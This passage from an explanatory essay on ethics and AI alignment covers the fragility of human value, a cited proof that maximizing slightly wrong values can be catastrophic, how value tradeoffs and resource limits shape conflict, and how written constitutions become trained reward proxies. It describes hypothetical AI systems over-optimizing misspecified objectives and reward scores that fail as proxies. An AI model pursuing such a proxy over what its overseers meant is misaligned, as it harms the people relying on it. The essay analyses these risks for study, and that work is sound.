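Critics reply that any useful agent has to compare plans, and so needs something like an evaluator of its own. If it considers enough plans, it will tend to choose one that it has overrated, as the foundation did with its charities. Unlike a program that aims for high grades, Turner's agent at least has a reason to guard against this, because choosing an overrated plan would get it fewer diamonds. But it can only guard against what counts as a mistake by its own standards, so if it has learned a slightly different idea of a diamond from ours, it won't treat the difference as a mistake.

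For the same reason, the proposal doesn't answer an objection to a theory's aim. An agent that valued pleasure itself would still want the universe of blissful minds, because a rising reward signal in a circuit that felt nothing wouldn't satisfy it.

### How slight a mistake is dangerous

All these designs respond to the worry that human value is "fragile", meaning that if something optimizes the world for a slightly altered version of human values, the result will be worthless by the original ones. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) credits Yudkowsky with this use of the word.

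Cross and colleagues give every state of the world a value from 0 to 1. They suppose that training can guarantee that a machine's values differ noticeably from ours in only a tiny share of states. They prove that, however strict the guarantee, some values satisfy it and still lead to the worst possible state when a sufficiently powerful agent maximizes them. They construct an example by adding a thin spike to our own values at the state we like least. They admit that such values aren't very natural and that they have shown only that such values exist, without estimating how likely training is to produce them.

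Whether maximizing slightly wrong values can lead to catastrophe depends on what "slightly" means. If a machine's values never differ from ours by more than 0.01 in any state, maximizing them leads to an outcome at most 0.02 worse by our values than our favourite, because the machine can overrate its choice by 0.01 and underrate our favourite by 0.01. So a catastrophe requires a large error somewhere, though perhaps in very few states.

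Another of their results concerns a machine that values everything we value but weighs it differently. A restaurant's AI might value both the number of meals and its customers' satisfaction, yet give up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals. How much value we lose from such a difference depends on the available options. Suppose Anna counts happiness twice as much as beauty, and Ben does the reverse. If Anna arranges Neth's original world to suit herself, Ben still gets about 90 percent of the value he could have had, because each extra unit of happiness takes twice as much to produce as the last. If happiness and beauty take the same amount to produce, and that amount never rises, Anna chooses only happiness and Ben gets half.

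The argument does not require the optimizer to be a machine, and Anna and Ben are people. With enough power, a follower of the average view might keep only one ecstatic person alive, while a follower of the total view might fill the galaxy with modest lives, and each would be appalled by the other's world. Anyone who expects disaster from an AI with slightly wrong values should therefore also worry about an all-powerful human, unless the two differ in some relevant way. People with different values do live together, but usually none of them can arrange the world alone.

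The incentive to fight also depends on how much each side gains from having everything. Suppose the value of R units of resources is R/(R + 1). A side gets about 0.990 with all 100 units and about 0.980 with 50, so neither has much to gain from a fight. If value instead rises in proportion to resources, a side that shares equally gets only half the value of having everything. Value that levels off violates Cowen's axiom of nonvanishing value, so a feature that counts as a fault in a theory can make an agent much easier to coexist with.

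We don't know whether to expect extreme optimization. A perfect optimizer needs only enough power to go to extremes, not unusually strong desires. But a very capable agent might not rank everything by one function. It might have many motives, some easy to satisfy and others about how it behaves, and it might have rivals. How strongly an agent optimizes matters most when two sets of values are close, as the total and average views are in familiar cases. When they are far apart, even mild optimization for one can produce bad results by the other, as when a developer with an ordinary desire for a car park ruins a meadow.

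### Written principles and trained judgement

AI companies don't currently guide their models by giving them one moral theory to maximize. Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 that sets out values and priorities in ordinary prose, along with a few absolute prohibitions, and relies mostly on the model's judgement to apply them. OpenAI's document for its models likewise contains no instruction to maximize the total of anything. Neither text defines a highest-scoring universe, so the Golem Genie would have trouble using either one.

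Training still involves optimization. Marklund and colleagues note that developers can derive a reward from a constitution and train a model to score well on it. The score is a proxy for what the constitution's writers meant, and it can fail as the medical rubrics did. Developers often stop training early and then freeze the model, which limits how far the score is optimized. Some researchers worry that a frozen model may still behave as if it were optimizing an objective about outcomes, even though it isn't explicitly doing so. Marklund and colleagues leave open when such models are safe.

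Trained judgement is also learned from familiar cases, which fit several theories about equally well, so a model's developers may not discover which theory it follows until it faces an unfamiliar case. They can test it on extreme cases beforehand, but they must then decide which answers are right. If a user asks for help with a plan to replace humanity with happier beings, some versions of hedonism imply that refusing is a mistake, while most people would think it obviously correct.

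Moral philosophy therefore still matters to the choice of design, because limits on an agent can prevent good results as well as bad ones. A hedonist who was certain of her theory, and certain that a machine could measure pleasure, would think a quantilizer would waste most of the pleasure the universe could contain. Someone who thinks that the universe of blissful minds would be a catastrophe should gladly accept the limits. Before they can agree on how cautious the machine should be, they have to compare that universe with the alternatives, and a philosopher who presents it as a counterexample asks them to make the same comparison.
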